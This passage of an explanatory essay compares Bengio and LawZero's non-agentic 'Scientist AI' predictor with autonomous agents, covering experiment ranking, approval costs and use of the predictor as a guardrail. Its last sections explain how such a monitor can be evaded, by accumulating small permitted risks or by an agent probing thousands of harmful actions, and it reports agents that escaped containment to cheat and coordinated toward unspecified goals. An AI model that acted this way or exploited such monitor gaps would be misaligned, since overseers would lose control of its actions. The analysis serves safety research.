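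A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build a predictor with no concept of itself. A predictor that affects the world can often predict better if its model includes that fact, so training may well produce such a concept. Byrnes agreed that even Solomonoff induction was a doubtful example, since the programs it selects might have a concept of themselves. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself, yet it produces ever more things that evolve.

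Byrnes also recognised that something has to decide which parts of the world the machine should model most accurately, and suggested that programmers could do this by hand. That might work for broad topics such as cancer, but it is harder to see how programmers could make the thousands of small internal decisions that a difficult calculation requires.

Byrnes's oracle ignores the effects of its own answers, whereas LawZero's predictor is supposed to forecast them accurately, while its training gives it no reason to prefer some effects over others. LawZero's version is more useful, because a guardrail has to predict what releasing an answer will do. But a manipulator would also need that ability, so the safety of LawZero's design depends more on the training.

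### Experiments that people carry out

Neither design explains how a machine that only answers questions could do hard science. Existing data don't settle most open scientific questions, so researchers have to run experiments, build instruments, abandon theories that fail and sometimes keep going for decades. When they choose each step for its expected result and return to the question after every setback, they are pursuing a goal. If the best predictions come only from such work, the best predictor might have to be an agent, or part of one.

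Under the 2025 proposal, the machine would rank experiments and people would carry them out. A good experiment should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. To estimate this, the system would pick a possible experiment, sample a theory, and simulate the result it predicts. After many simulations, a network could learn to estimate an experiment's value directly, and a second network could learn to propose valuable ones. People would run the experiments they approved, add the results to the data, and ask the system for more.

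For example, suppose theories A and B are equally likely, so that the uncertainty is one bit. (The numbers are invented.)

| Proposal | Chance of a positive result if A is true | Chance of a positive result if B is true | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Survey | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Build a detector | No result yet | No result yet | 0 bits |
| Build a detector and use it | 99% | 1% | 0.92 bits |

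The machine can calculate that the blood test is far better than the survey without having a goal that anybody perform it. Like Karnofsky's route planner, it scores each option as if somebody will carry it out. Training on simulated results also does not reward it for persuading a laboratory to follow its advice. Bengio and colleagues still warn that a system might propose tampering with the sources of information, and they would exclude such options from the experiments it considers.

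The detector is a harder case. Ranking one step at a time puts building the detector last, even though building it and then using it is the best plan. The system has to rank whole research programmes to find that plan. Ten options at each of five stages give 100,000 possible sequences, without counting changes of plan after surprising results. According to the proposal itself, asking for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because a plan that scores well may involve seizing resources. People could keep the long-term aim themselves and ask only for the next step, but they would then have to recognise for themselves when a step that looks worthless is worth taking.

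How much human approval slows research depends on how long each experiment takes. Spending a week approving a year-long clinical trial adds about 2% to the total time, but spending a minute approving a one-second calculation makes the work take 61 times as long. People could approve such calculations in batches or let a program run them inside a sealed computer, though the second option gives the program some control over the research.

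### What agents achieved in 2026

Agents have already produced remarkable results in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

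Together, the agents had up to 880,000 hours of working time. If each had made one choice an hour (an invented rate) and a person had spent a minute approving each choice, the approvals would have taken one person about seven working years. A system that waited for a person's approval at every step could not have worked at this speed.

This result shows that agents can solve very hard problems, but it doesn't show that a predictor couldn't. Nobody has given a Scientist AI the same problem and the same computing power. Mathematics may suit the design fairly well, because it needs no laboratory. The design in the 2026 paper includes a component called the *Explainer*, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Searching for a proof this way would still involve many internal decisions, but the system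 wouldn't need to act outside the computer.

The 2025 proposal cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a successful predictor. AlphaFold transformed part of biology without choosing any experiments. But people had already defined the problem and collected the data, so its success is weak evidence that a predictor could manage a whole research project.

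For laboratory science, the most direct rival to Bengio's design is the autonomous "AI Scientist", which forms hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results in a continuous loop. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) says that researchers still debate whether such systems can discover new rules of nature or only work out consequences of what they have already seen. (ARIA is a British agency that funds research.)

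Agents have also failed in serious ways. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. A fair comparison should count these failures as well as the proofs. So far the evidence favours agents on ability, which gives developers who want results soon a strong reason to use them.

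### A predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents anyway, and one of the main uses they propose for Scientist AI is as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and other controls check the decision before the agent acts.

The 2026 paper states that such a system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. This is also true when three lines of code turn a predictor into an agent, but here the goals can be in several places. The agent that proposes the patch may have goals from its own training, and the surrounding program has a written rule about which risks to accept. The predictor supplies probabilities to both.

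The written rule can influence events, as the example of the newspaper forecasting a bank run shows. The chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing, but publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that forecast correct. LawZero's predictor would estimate the effect of publishing each one, and the surrounding program could be written to choose the safest. It would then publish 10% because of that forecast's effect on depositors. The whole system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. Its aim of preventing bank runs is in a rule that anyone can inspect, which is much better than having to look for it among billions of parameters.

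The guardrail's rule can fail even though it is readable. It compares the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without each answer. Suppose the initial chance of harm is 1% and the rule lets each answer raise the log-odds by 0.01. If the increases add up, 1,000 permitted answers raise the chance of harm to 99.6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require a limit on the total risk, but leave the method for enforcing it to future work.

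An untrusted agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 5,000 different harmful actions has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The safety theorem doesn't cover this case. Its argument is that a predictor is unlikely to make many coordinated mistakes by accident, but an agent could find scattered mistakes and combine them deliberately. The 2025 proposal would require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It also suggests that building the agent out of Scientist AI may be a safer starting point, because the part that proposes actions would then have no goals left over from its own training.
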